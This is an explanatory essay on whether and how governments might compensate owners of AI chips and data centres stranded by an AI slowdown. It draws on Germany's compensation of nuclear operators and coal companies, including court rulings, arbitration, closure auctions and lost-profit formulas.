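# Compensating owners of AI compute for stranded assets to make a slowdown possible

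## What is stranded-asset compensation, and why might an AI slowdown involve it?

A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value before the end of its expected life because rules, technology or demand have changed. Stranded-asset compensation is a public payment to the owner when a government measure caused the loss. Power stations are a familiar example. Germany paid the operators of nuclear and coal plants it wanted closed early, and regulators in many US states let utilities charge customers for the cost of plants that were retired early.

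AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them, could be stranded in the same way. Several groups of researchers, and recently the head of one of the largest AI companies, want governments to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. Here, a slowdown means any binding limit on the pace of AI development, a pause is a temporary stop, and a halt is an open-ended one. A strict enough limit would leave companies with chips, buildings and contracts worth much less than they paid for them.

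The public might pay compensation for three reasons. First, a government that takes property may be legally required to pay for it. Second, compensation might reduce opposition from incumbents, the firms that already own assets or earn profits in the activity to be restricted. They have a great deal to lose and the means to resist. Third, compensation is arguably fair, since the owners built lawfully and often with official encouragement. The argument against it is that investors in a risky technology expect high returns because they might lose their money. They also had warning, since a widely signed open letter asked for a pause on large AI experiments as early as 2023.

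### Measuring the loss

Suppose a company buys a data centre, including its chips, for $10 billion and writes it off evenly over six years, recording about $1.67 billion of depreciation a year. If the government closes the site after two years, the company will have recorded about $3.33 billion of depreciation. The remaining $6.67 billion is the site's book value, which is its original cost minus the depreciation recorded so far.

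Book value is useful because an auditor can check it, but it depends on a guess about how long the equipment will stay useful. If the same company had chosen a four-year life for the same chips, their book value after two years would be $5 billion.

Market value is what a willing buyer would have paid for the asset just before people began to expect the measure. It depends on what the site is expected to earn, not on what it cost to build. If newer chips are about to undercut the old ones, the site might earn $2 billion after running costs in its third year, then $1.4 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.5 billion in the next three. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth about $4 billion today, well below book value. If chips stay scarce instead and the site earns $3 billion in each of the four years, it is worth about $9.5 billion.

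The definition uses the value "just before the measure was expected" because the expectation of closure itself lowers the price. If rumours convince buyers that the $4 billion site has a 30 percent chance of being closed without payment, they will offer only about $2.8 billion. A government that paid this lower price would be using its own threat to reduce the compensation.

Another measure is forgone profit, which is what the owner would have earned from the asset if the government had not intervened. This can be far above market value. For example, an AI developer that planned to train its next model at the site might claim the profits on that model, which no buyer of the building would have paid for. Forgone profit can also be close to zero, since an owner whose only tenant was about to go bankrupt may have had no profit to lose, whatever the accounts showed. The measure is difficult to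 rely on because it requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention, and the owner claiming compensation is the one who knows most about that.

On any of these measures, the loss is only the difference between what the owner had before and has left. If the closed site's land and used chips still sell for $1 billion, the loss at book value is $5.67 billion. If the rule forbids training new models but lets companies keep running old ones, the site may keep much of its value.

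### What counts as compensation

Compensation here means a public payment for a loss that a government measure causes. In a compulsory purchase, the government takes the asset or the right to use it without needing the owner's consent, and a statute or a court sets the price. In a voluntary buyout, the owner agrees to close the asset or give up the right to use it in exchange for a payment. An owner who can refuse will hold out for at least what the asset is worth to them, which they usually know better than the government does. In practice, the two can overlap. If a government announces that it will close every site in five years and then invites offers from owners willing to close sooner, the offers are voluntary only in a limited sense, because the sites will have to close anyway.

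Public debate often confuses stranded-asset compensation with two other kinds of payment. Aid to workers and regions goes to people who don't own the asset, such as the technicians at a data centre or the town that depends on its property taxes. A government can pay generously for this aid and give the owner nothing, or do the reverse. A rescue, such as the US government's support for banks in 2008, goes to firms that fail in the market rather than firms that lose something because of a rule.

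The difference between compensation and rescue could matter a lot for AI, because the building boom might end on its own. A company whose data centres had already lost their tenants would have a strong incentive to blame a slowdown for losses it would have suffered anyway.

### Who would lose

| Owner | What it owns | How a slowdown could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Chip designs, factories, order books | Sales fall and factories stand idle |
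| Cloud companies | Data centres and the chips in them | Customers need less capacity for training |
| Data-centre landlords | Land, buildings, power connections | Tenants leave or stop paying |
| Lenders | Loans secured on chips, buildings or leases | Borrowers default and the collateral is worth little |
| AI developers | Models, unfinished research, long contracts for rented compute | They cannot train new models but may still owe the rent |
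| Utilities | Power plants and lines built for data centres | Demand never arrives, and other customers may have to cover the cost |

The companies best known for AI mostly do not own the machines they use. Galileo Research (2026), using data from the research group Epoch AI, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the largest consumers of compute but says they own none of the physical infrastructure. Microsoft, by the same tally, owns about 6 gigawatts of capacity and uses about 2 gigawatts for its own AI, while the rest serves its cloud customers. xAI built its own Colossus data centres but has leased the first of them to Anthropic.

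Who bears the loss when a site closes depends on the contracts. Suppose a landlord owns the $10 billion data centre from the earlier example, an AI developer rents it, and a bank has lent $6 billion with the site as its only collateral. Closure leaves land and used chips worth $1 billion. If the lease obliges the developer to keep paying rent, the developer bears the whole loss. If the lease lets the developer walk away, the landlord loses its stake of $0.67 billion and the bank loses $5 billion. All three could claim compensation. If the government paid every claim in full, it would pay more than once for the same building, but if it paid only the landlord, it might not compensate the party that bore the loss.

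Some of the losses in the table are not stranded assets. A firm that designs chips but outsources manufacturing would mainly forgo profit on future sales, while a firm that owns a chip factory has a physical asset that may have no comparable alternative use.

### What the proposals would restrict

How much would be stranded depends on the kind of slowdown, and the proposals now in circulation are very far apart.

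The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that might last for decades. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly four times the proposed ceiling.

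Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds that chip factories would have to accept monitoring or shut down, and that a data centre would close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. Owners could keep running existing models at monitored sites, but they would lose the business of training bigger ones, which is what they built many of the largest sites for.

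In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published Plan A, which would let AI development continue under joint control by the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the two countries strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, until development pauses in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of the best human minds. The plan also limits the growth of compute through caps and permits.

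A chip that moves to a licensed site may keep most of its value, and may even gain value if the caps make compute scarce. But the building it leaves behind, including the power connection, may lose much of its value while the owner still owes the mortgage.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading AI company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, Amodei would rather hold models at capability checkpoints than limit the compute that goes into them, because he thinks companies could game compute limits more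 easily. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Very little compute would be stranded under a rule of this kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic is already waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and is delaying the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. If the $10 billion data centre stood completely idle for six weeks, it would depreciate by about $190 million. It would not stand idle, though, because the company could use the chips to serve customers.

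*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require AI companies to spend perhaps 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable, while revenue kept coming in. The post warns that an international pause without preparation could be far more costly, since each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time. The amount of compensation needed may therefore depend on how much technical preparation governments do beforehand, as well as on how strict they want to be.

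These differences are still debated. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei's measures fall short, and that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

### Who has proposed paying the owners?

Hardly anyone who proposes an AI slowdown also proposes compensating the owners of AI compute. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but MIRI's article-by-article summary has no provision for paying the firms that bear them. The full report does include a remark on the Takings Clause, the rule in the US Constitution that the government must pay for property it takes. Alexander describes how the two governments would gather up the world's chips but doesn't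 mention a price, and the large payments he describes are a dividend to citizens. Amodei's three steps also include no payment to owners, which is less surprising because they would take little away.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader suggested going further and destroying a large share of existing chips and the factories that make them. The reader granted that compensating the companies would be expensive, and thought a stock-market crash and industry outcry would be among the main political obstacles to either plan. The comment mentioned compensation only in passing and gave no figures for what the companies would receive. No one seems to have worked out a scheme for AI that specifies who would be paid, for which assets, and how their losses would be measured.

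Whether compensation would be worth offering depends on its cost, its effect on incentives, and whether it would win political consent for a slowdown. The cost could be large and is hard to estimate, because there are many data centres and a single one can be worth $4 billion or $9.5 billion depending on the forecast. Companies that expect the public to cover their losses may also build more than they otherwise would, which economists call moral hazard. And it is far from certain that payment would win political consent, because an owner who believes that AI will be worth trillions may take the money and keep fighting the slowdown, or refuse any sum that a legislature would approve.

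## Why did Germany pay Vattenfall and other operators for closing nuclear plants?

In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.428 billion for the early closure of their nuclear plants. The closures were lawful, and most of the companies' losses went uncompensated. Germany had to pay because parliament had promised the companies in 2002 and again in 2010 that their plants could keep running, and it broke both promises in 2011.

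### Two promises and a reversal

Before 2002, German nuclear plants could run without a time limit. A government of Social Democrats and Greens wanted to end nuclear power, and it negotiated the terms with the utilities before parliament wrote them into law. The law gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce from January 2000, rather than a closing date, and the plant had to shut once it reached that amount. The amounts were based on a working life of 32 years, which the government considered long enough for owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. Together they came to 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), about what one average plant would produce in 262 years. Owners could transfer output between plants, usually from an older one to a newer one.

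The utility RWE received an output allocation for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had already closed, and could use it only by transferring it to other plants. In return, RWE dropped a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its application for a licence.

In 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel decided that Germany needed nuclear power for longer, as a bridge to renewable energy. On 28 October the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to add 1,804 TWh to the plants' output allowances, enough for each to run 12 more years on average. The law took effect in December. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium, and that summer parliament cancelled the extra output and set closing dates for the first time. Eight of the country's 17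 reactors closed for good at once, according to *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* (World Nuclear News). The rest had to close in stages by the end of 2022.

The companies therefore lost the whole extension, and some would also have to close plants before producing all the electricity the 2002 law allowed.

### What the Constitutional Court required

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*. The German constitution requires compensation for expropriation, but the judges held that a state expropriates property only if it acquires the property or passes it to someone else. Here the state had only stopped the owners from using their plants. The state normally owes nothing for such a restriction, even if it leaves the property almost worthless. It must pay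 when the burden on the owner would otherwise be out of proportion to the public benefit.

The court also gave parliament unusually wide freedom over nuclear power, because the technology carries extreme risks and depends on public acceptance. The companies argued that parliament had acted irrationally, since Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. The court agreed that it had revealed nothing new, but held that parliament could change its mind about a known risk.

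On this reasoning the companies received nothing for the cancelled extension, although it was almost twice as large as the output they had left from 2002. They had done nothing to earn the extension, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy and climate policy, and they had been able to count on it for only a few months.

The output allotted in 2002 had much stronger protection. Parliament had granted it to compensate the owners for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely, and the government had guaranteed them undisturbed operation in the meantime. The judges held that a new political view of nuclear risk was not enough to justify ending such an arrangement early. They also rejected the argument that decades of public subsidy had weakened the owners' claim to their plants.

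The closing dates affected the companies unequally. Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh that it could not produce in its own plants, roughly 30 percent of its original allocation. RWE would be left with 36 to 42 TWh, or 5 to 6 percent. E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW, could produce their full allocations with capacity to spare. In theory, Vattenfall and RWE could have sold their surplus to these competitors, but the court did not think they should have to, because two buyers with limited needs could largely dictate the price.

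The unusable output amounted to about eight and a half years of production from a single plant. The court pointed out that parliament could have prevented this shortfall by arranging the closing dates differently, without delaying the final exit in 2022. Vattenfall's shortfall came mainly from the Krümmel plant, which had to close after about 27 years when every other plant got roughly the standard 32. The judges found no good reason for treating it differently.

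The court also required compensation for investments that owners had made because of the 2010 extension. RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 and spent nothing more on upgrading it. Only investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and the cut-off date of 16 March 2011, when the ministry announced the moratorium, could qualify. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement a year before the vote, but the judges held that anyone who invested before parliament voted did so at their own risk.

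Parliament could make up for the lost output by letting some plants run longer, guaranteeing that the companies could sell their surplus on reasonable terms, or paying them. A payment had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of what they had lost, and parliament could not compensate the same loss twice. Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to act.

### The failed law of 2018

Parliament first tried to compensate the owners cheaply. A 2018 law promised to pay them for any output allowance still unused at the end of 2022, but only if they had first made a serious effort to sell it. The government expected the scheme to cost hundreds of millions of euros, according to an AFP report in Business Recorder.

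Vattenfall went back to court and won. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020*, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the law had never taken effect. Parliament had specified that the law would take effect only after the European Commission, which polices state aid to companies, approved it or issued a binding statement. The government had obtained only an informal letter from the Commission's competition department.

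The judges added that the law would have failed even if it had taken effect, mainly because of the duty to sell. An owner who received a low offer could not know whether the government would later consider it reasonable, and so had to accept a bad price or risk getting nothing. Nine years after the first closures, the companies still had no valid right to payment, and parliament had to start again.

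### Vattenfall's claim under an investment treaty

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, which gave it a second way to seek compensation that its German competitors lacked. Germany and Sweden had both joined the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border energy investments. Members promise to treat investors from other member countries fairly and not to expropriate them without compensation. An investor who believes a government has broken these promises can take it to arbitration without going through that country's courts. The arbitrators, usually three, cannot strike down a law, but they can order the government to pay damages.

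Vattenfall brought its case in 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the World Bank Group's arbitration body in Washington. *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record kept by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, lists the claim at €4.7 billion. Vattenfall alleged, among other things, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation, in which a government destroys most of an investment's value without formally taking ownership. This definition is broader than the German court's, so an investor can allege expropriation under a treaty even where that court has found none.

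Germany tried to stop or shrink the case. All but one of the claimants were German companies that Vattenfall controlled, and the treaty protects only foreign investors. Shiralkar explains in *Vattenfall Dispute Settled* that one clause of the treaty treats a local company under foreign control as foreign for the purpose of arbitration. Germany planned to argue that this clause let the subsidiaries join the case but gave them no rights of their own, so Vattenfall could recover only in proportion to its shareholding. Shiralkar doubts the argument would have worked, because it would let a company bring a claim without any rights to enforce.

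A more serious objection to Vattenfall's claim came from EU law. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* that EU law did not allow arbitration under an investment treaty between two member states. The tribunal rejected Germany's attempt to use this ruling against Vattenfall, but it remained unclear whether EU courts would enforce an award. On 3 March 2021 an adviser to the court advised that EU law also barred claims under the Energy Charter Treaty by investors from one EU country against another. Germany announced its settlement two days later, before the arbitrators had decided whether it was liable.

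### How the settlement priced lost output

The federal environment ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU* (Bundesumweltministerium) sets out the terms agreed with the utilities. The federal government's bill to put them into law, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung 2021), gives the exact amounts.

| Company | For unusable output (€ million) | For devalued investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
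|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON (through its subsidiary PreussenElektra) | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The government paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that a company could not produce in its own plants. It says it calculated this figure by taking actual electricity prices from 2019 onward, subtracting the full cost of production, and accounting for interest and tax. It wanted to leave RWE and Vattenfall as well off as competitors who could still produce and sell their allocations. An audit firm reviewed the method for the government and judged the result appropriate, but the bill does not include the price and cost figures used in the calculation.

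This measure of forgone profit was easier to apply than usual because the 2002 law had already fixed the quantity of electricity. The two sides mainly had to agree on a profit per unit.

The government paid RWE €860 million for 25.9 TWh that it could not use, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. Vattenfall's payment was harder to calculate because it owned two of its closed plants, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, together with E.ON. E.ON had no right to compensation for these plants because it could use its share of the output elsewhere. The settlement therefore divided the output according to each company's stake, and the government paid Vattenfall the full rate for about 35.4 TWh.

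Vattenfall had rights to generate another 13 TWh, which E.ON could still use in its own reactors. E.ON agreed to buy these rights for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the government paid Vattenfall the remaining €19.30. This saved the public about €181 million. Vattenfall received €1.606 billion in total, of which the government paid €1.425 billion.

The payments for investments were much smaller. In a 2016 statement, published by FluxEnergie as *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*, E.ON said it had invested several hundred million euros in extending the lives of its plants. It received €42.5 million. Part of the difference may be because the court's ruling covered only investments made within a period of less than five months.

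In return, the companies ended all their lawsuits, including the arbitration, and gave up the right to bring new ones over the phase-out. The government could have saved money by letting some reactors run longer, which the court had allowed, but it refused because it wanted nuclear power to end as early as possible. It also expected any law passed without the companies' agreement to lead to several more years of litigation.

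### Did Germany pay too much?

The environmental group BUND welcomed the agreement but called the compensation much too high, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Jochen Flasbarth, then state secretary in the environment ministry, replied that the amount was far below what the companies had expected and what Vattenfall had sought in arbitration. Environment minister Svenja Schulze made the same point when the cabinet approved the bill, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. In *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, Vattenfall described the deal as a conservative reading of the court rulings that it could accept.

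The government's defence, that Vattenfall received only about 30 percent of the €4.7 billion it had claimed, is accurate but not very informative, because a claimant chooses its own opening figure. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that investors usually inflate such claims, and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. He thinks Vattenfall had lost its leverage and Germany should have kept fighting, because EU law might have made any award unenforceable.

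This criticism gives too little weight to the Constitutional Court. Even if the arbitration had failed, Germany would still have owed Vattenfall compensation under its own constitution. The €1.425 billion also equals the value of the lost output at the agreed rates, with nothing added for the treaty claim. The arbitration may have helped Vattenfall negotiate a higher rate, but no one outside the talks can tell by how much.

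Critics have a stronger case against the rate itself. E.ON paid €13.92 for the right to produce a megawatt-hour, while the government valued the same right at €33.22, based on forgone profit. If the government had paid E.ON's price for the output that nobody could use, and added nothing to what E.ON paid for the output it bought, its bill for lost output would have been about €0.85 billion instead of €2.29 billion. But E.ON was by far the larger of only two possible buyers, and the court had already said that sellers should not have to depend on what those two would offer. Given the rulings, forgone profit was probably the right measure, though using it instead of the market price added more than €1.4 billion to the cost.

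### Why the promises cost more than the closures

About 94 percent of the compensation was for output that parliament had promised in 2002, and the other 6 percent was for investments that relied on the extension it promised in 2010. None of it was for the decision to end nuclear power. If the court had required Germany to buy back the whole 2010 extension at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, Germany would have owed about €60 billion, before any discount for the years it would have taken to produce the electricity. The court didn't require this because it saw the extension as a political favour that parliament could withdraw, whereas the companies had received the 2002 output in exchange for giving up a right.

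Germany's 2002 law also compensated the owners, mostly with time, by letting their plants run long enough to pay for themselves. The Constitutional Court prefers this approach, with exemptions and transition periods first and cash only where they are not enough. A similar transition for AI chips would be much shorter than one for reactors, because companies write chips off over a few years. Anyone who thinks the next few years of AI development are the dangerous ones would also find such a transition harder to accept.

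The rulings apply only to Germany and don't settle whether other countries would have to pay AI companies, but they suggest which kinds of official encouragement are likely to become expensive. By the German standard, companies gain no right to compensation when a minister urges them to build data centres or a coalition agreement promises to support them. They would probably gain one from a law that guarantees approved data centres ten years of operation in exchange for their owners' cooperation.

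If a plan moves chips into licensed data centres, as Plan A would, the owners will want to know how long their licences will last. A government could protect itself by reserving the right to shorten the licences without payment, but the owners would then have less reason to agree to the plan.

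## What did Germany pay for its coal exit, and was the price right?

Germany agreed to pay its coal companies more than its nuclear operators, even though parliament had made the coal companies no promise like the one that made the nuclear closures expensive. A 2020 law ends coal power in Germany by 2038 at the latest. Under it, two companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, are due to receive up to €4.35 billion, compared with €2.43 billion for the four nuclear operators. Owners of plants that burn hard coal received much less because they had to compete for the money.

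The law largely followed the advice of a commission drawn from politics, business and civil society, which the government had appointed in 2018 to find a compromise. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which reviewed the payments to RWE, the government also considered relying on the EU's carbon market, where power plants must buy a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, or setting a national minimum carbon price. It rejected both because nobody could have known in advance which plants would close and when. Ordering the plants to close without payment would have fixed the dates, but the government saw this as a harsher interference with property.

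### How the hard-coal auctions worked

Hard-coal plants in Germany run on imported fuel, so an owner can close one without affecting a German mine. The Federal Network Agency, the country's energy regulator, held seven auctions for closing these plants between September 2020 and June 2023. Owners of small lignite plants could also bid.

Participating owners bid the payment per megawatt (MW) of capacity they would accept to stop burning coal for good. The law set a maximum bid in advance, which fell over time. The agency then divided each bid by the plant's recent yearly emissions per MW. If two owners both asked for €80,000 per MW, and one plant had emitted 4,000 tonnes of CO2 per MW a year and the other 2,000, the dirtier plant cost €20 per tonne of yearly emissions and the cleaner one €40. The agency accepted the cheapest bids per tonne until it had enough capacity, but in later rounds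 it penalised bids from plants that the grid needed. Winners received the amount they had bid, and after a short transition they could no longer sell coal power from those plants.

Owners who held out for a higher payment risked getting nothing. If an auction for closures due from 2024 attracted too few bids, the agency could order the oldest remaining plants to close without payment. From 2027, the agency orders all closures.

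| Auction | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Capacity sought (GW) | Capacity accepted (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 165,000 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| January 2021 | 155,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| April 2021 | 155,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| October 2021 | 116,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| March 2022 | 107,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| August 2022 | 98,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| June 2023 | 89,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first auction went well for the government. Owners offered more capacity than it wanted, and the winners accepted about €66,000 per MW on average, or 40 percent of the ceiling, for a total of €317 million. One of the winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had cost about €3 billion and had opened only in 2015. RWE received €216 million of the total for two other plants, so Vattenfall received at most about €100 million for Moorburg. Paying book value for the plant would have cost the government many times what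 its owner was willing to accept.

Competition faded in April 2021, when the agency received too few bids to meet its target and the average payment rose to about €103,000 per MW. Three of the next four auctions also received too few bids. An owner who expects every bid to win has no reason to ask for less than the ceiling, so in these rounds the government relied on lowering the ceiling to limit the cost.

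Even if every winner after the first round had bid the maximum, the seven auctions would have cost about €1.1 billion for 10.7 gigawatts (GW), or roughly €105 million per GW. The lignite companies negotiated an average of €483 million per GW, according to the German government's figure in *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the European Commission's decision to open its investigation.

### Why the lignite companies could negotiate

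Part of this gap reflects real differences between the fuels. Lignite plants are cheaper to run, so they usually earn more, and closing one also affects the mine beside it. Lignite contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so each plant depends on its local mine, whose owner must plan mining and restoration decades ahead.

The government said it did not hold an auction mainly because closing sites in a random order could have left mines without plants or plants without fuel. An auction would also have had few bidders, because RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, then owned by Czech investors, controlled about 90 percent of lignite capacity. A government buying out AI data centres would probably also have few bidders, because a few companies own much of the capacity in the largest ones.

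The 2020 law promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, in 15 yearly instalments. In a contract that parliament approved in January 2021, the companies accepted a closing date for each unit and gave up their right to sue. The law did not explain how the government arrived at the two sums. This became a problem because EU countries need the European Commission's consent before they give a company an advantage over its competitors.

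### What German law required

A payment that only settles a legal debt gives a company no advantage. The Commission therefore had to work out what German courts would have awarded RWE if the government had simply ordered its plants to close, and it concluded that the courts would have awarded nothing.

As in the nuclear case, the state only restricted how the owners used their plants, which normally requires no payment. RWE argued that lignite deserved the same protection as nuclear power. The European Commission disagreed, because parliament had never guaranteed lignite plants a fixed amount of output. It also cited a 2009 German case in which stricter welfare rules applied to a laying-hen farm whose owner had expected to need 15 to 20 years to recover its investment. The court held that the law does not shield owners from new rules for as long as they need to recover their investments.

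Fourteen of RWE's 16 units would have had no book value left by the closing dates in the law. The other two, which opened in 2012, would still have had a combined book value of about €570 million in March 2030. The Commission thought that several years' notice was probably enough compensation for those two, and that even a sympathetic court would have awarded far less than €2.6 billion.

The payment therefore counted as state aid. The Commission could still approve it if it was no larger than necessary, which in practice meant that it could not exceed the lost profits and extra costs caused by early closure.

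### How Germany estimated the lost profits

The government first modelled the European electricity market for every hour up to 2040, estimating the price of power, whether each lignite plant would run, and what it would earn after paying for fuel, carbon permits and fixed costs. Consultants compared these earnings with what the plants would earn if they closed on the agreed dates, and discounted the difference at 7.5 percent a year.

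By the consultants' calculations, RWE and LEAG would both receive less than they would lose. RWE's lost profits had a present value of €1.525 billion, while its instalments, discounted in the same way, were worth €1.337 billion. For LEAG, the figures were €1.291 billion and €0.565 billion.

The European Commission doubted this for several reasons. The model assumed that RWE's plants would otherwise have run for 48 to 70 years, while a government-commissioned study of mining costs assumed 40 to 55. More than half of RWE's lost profit came from four units that would close after 2030 but that, in the model, would otherwise have run until as late as 2061. Without them, the loss fell to €0.64 billion, less than half the value of the payment. The model also included 14 more years of profit from one old unit, Niederaußem D, although the government could not confirm that the unit met pollution limits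 due to take effect within months.

LEAG's figures depended on two mine extensions for which it did not yet have permits. Without the extensions, its lost profits were worth €371 million, well below the value of its payment. The model also used carbon prices from a 2018 forecast, which put a carbon permit at $25 in 2025. The actual average price had already reached €53 by 2021.

### RWE's second calculation

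Before the Commission reached a decision, Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. In October 2022 RWE agreed with the government to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. Two older units, due to close at the end of 2022, would run for another 15 months to save gas. The payment stayed at €2.6 billion, but RWE would receive it in ten instalments instead of 15.

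The government also replaced its model with a much simpler calculation. It counted only eight units that had closed or would close by March 2025, and only their profits up to the end of 2026. It used the prices at which electricity and carbon permits were already trading for future delivery, instead of forecasting them. For most units that had already closed, it took these prices from the two weeks before closure. It also deducted the fixed costs of mining, which the first model had left out.

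In present value, the lost profits came to €2.2 billion and the payment to €1.7 billion. The Commission would not count profits for 2026, because lignite operators usually sell power no more than three years ahead, but the lost profits without that year still came to €2.0 billion. It approved the payment in December 2023.

This calculation was far easier to check. It also gave a high figure because of when the government made it. Power on the German day-ahead market averaged €30.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2020, and a carbon permit cost €25. A typical lignite plant needs about one permit per MWh, so it had roughly €5 left for fuel and all other costs. In 2022, with power at €235 and permits at €81, it had about €154 left.

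Eight local energy companies objected that the government was using wartime prices to justify a sum it had promised under completely different conditions. They had a point, because the government had settled on €2.6 billion in 2020, when neither it nor RWE could have expected those prices. It turned to them after its first justification failed.

The 2022 agreement also gives some reason to doubt the original model. RWE gave up more than eight years of operation at its three newest units and received only faster payment and 15 extra months at two old ones in return. Those months came during an energy crisis and were probably lucrative, but the trade suggests that RWE did not expect much profit from lignite in the 2030s. The original model included profits from the same units for two decades after that.

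### How LEAG's payment depends on later profits

LEAG would not agree to close everything by 2030, so the government could not use the same short calculation. Some of its plants can run until 2038, and nobody knows whether they would make money after that. The solution was to split the payment into a guaranteed part and a part that depends on future prices.

The two sides reached this compromise with the Commission in June 2024. Clean Energy Wire's *EU "in principle" approves €1.75 bln phase-out compensation* reported that about €1.2 billion would cover the fixed costs of leaving coal and up to €550 million would depend on whether the closed plants would have stayed profitable. The fixed costs include income support for workers who lose their jobs, extra spending on mines after they close, and interest LEAG loses by drawing on its mine-restoration savings sooner, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles'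 *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Parliament approved the revised contract on 6 November 2025 and the Commission gave its final consent on 18 November, as Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) records.

The contract, which the government submitted to parliament as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), contains the formula for lost power profits. Leaving out smaller items, such as income from selling heat and gypsum, it works like this:

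**payment for the year = (power price − fuel − carbon permits − avoidable fixed costs) × capacity × profitable hours × utilisation factor**

The power and carbon prices for each year come from the previous year's forward trading. The contract sets the cost of lignite at €1.97 per MWh of heat. It sets the fixed costs that closure avoids at about €31 per MWh of electricity for an older unit, rising by a few euros in later years. The regulator counts the hours in which the plant would have covered its running costs, then reduces that number if the plant ran for fewer profitable hours in its last three years than prices would have allowed.

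Suppose an older 500 MW unit turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, emits one tonne of CO2 per MWh, and would have run for 6,000 hours in a year. If power sells for €120 per MWh and a carbon permit costs €70, the unit would have made about €14 per MWh, so LEAG would receive about €43 million for that year. If permits cost €85 instead, the unit would have made a small loss and LEAG would receive nothing.

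The regulator repeats the calculation for up to five years after each unit closes, but stops if the result is zero or negative for two years in a row. No unit can earn a payment for any year after 2042, and LEAG's total cannot exceed €1.75 billion.

This answers the Commission's main objection, because the government no longer has to guess in 2020 what a plant will earn in 2040. But the formula has weaknesses. Closing a large plant reduces the power supply and raises prices, which makes the closed plant look more profitable than it would have been. RWE's calculation corrected for this by lowering its assumed power prices by up to 3.2 percent, but LEAG's formula has no such correction. In the example above, 3.2 percent of the power price is nearly €4, or more than a quarter of the profit.

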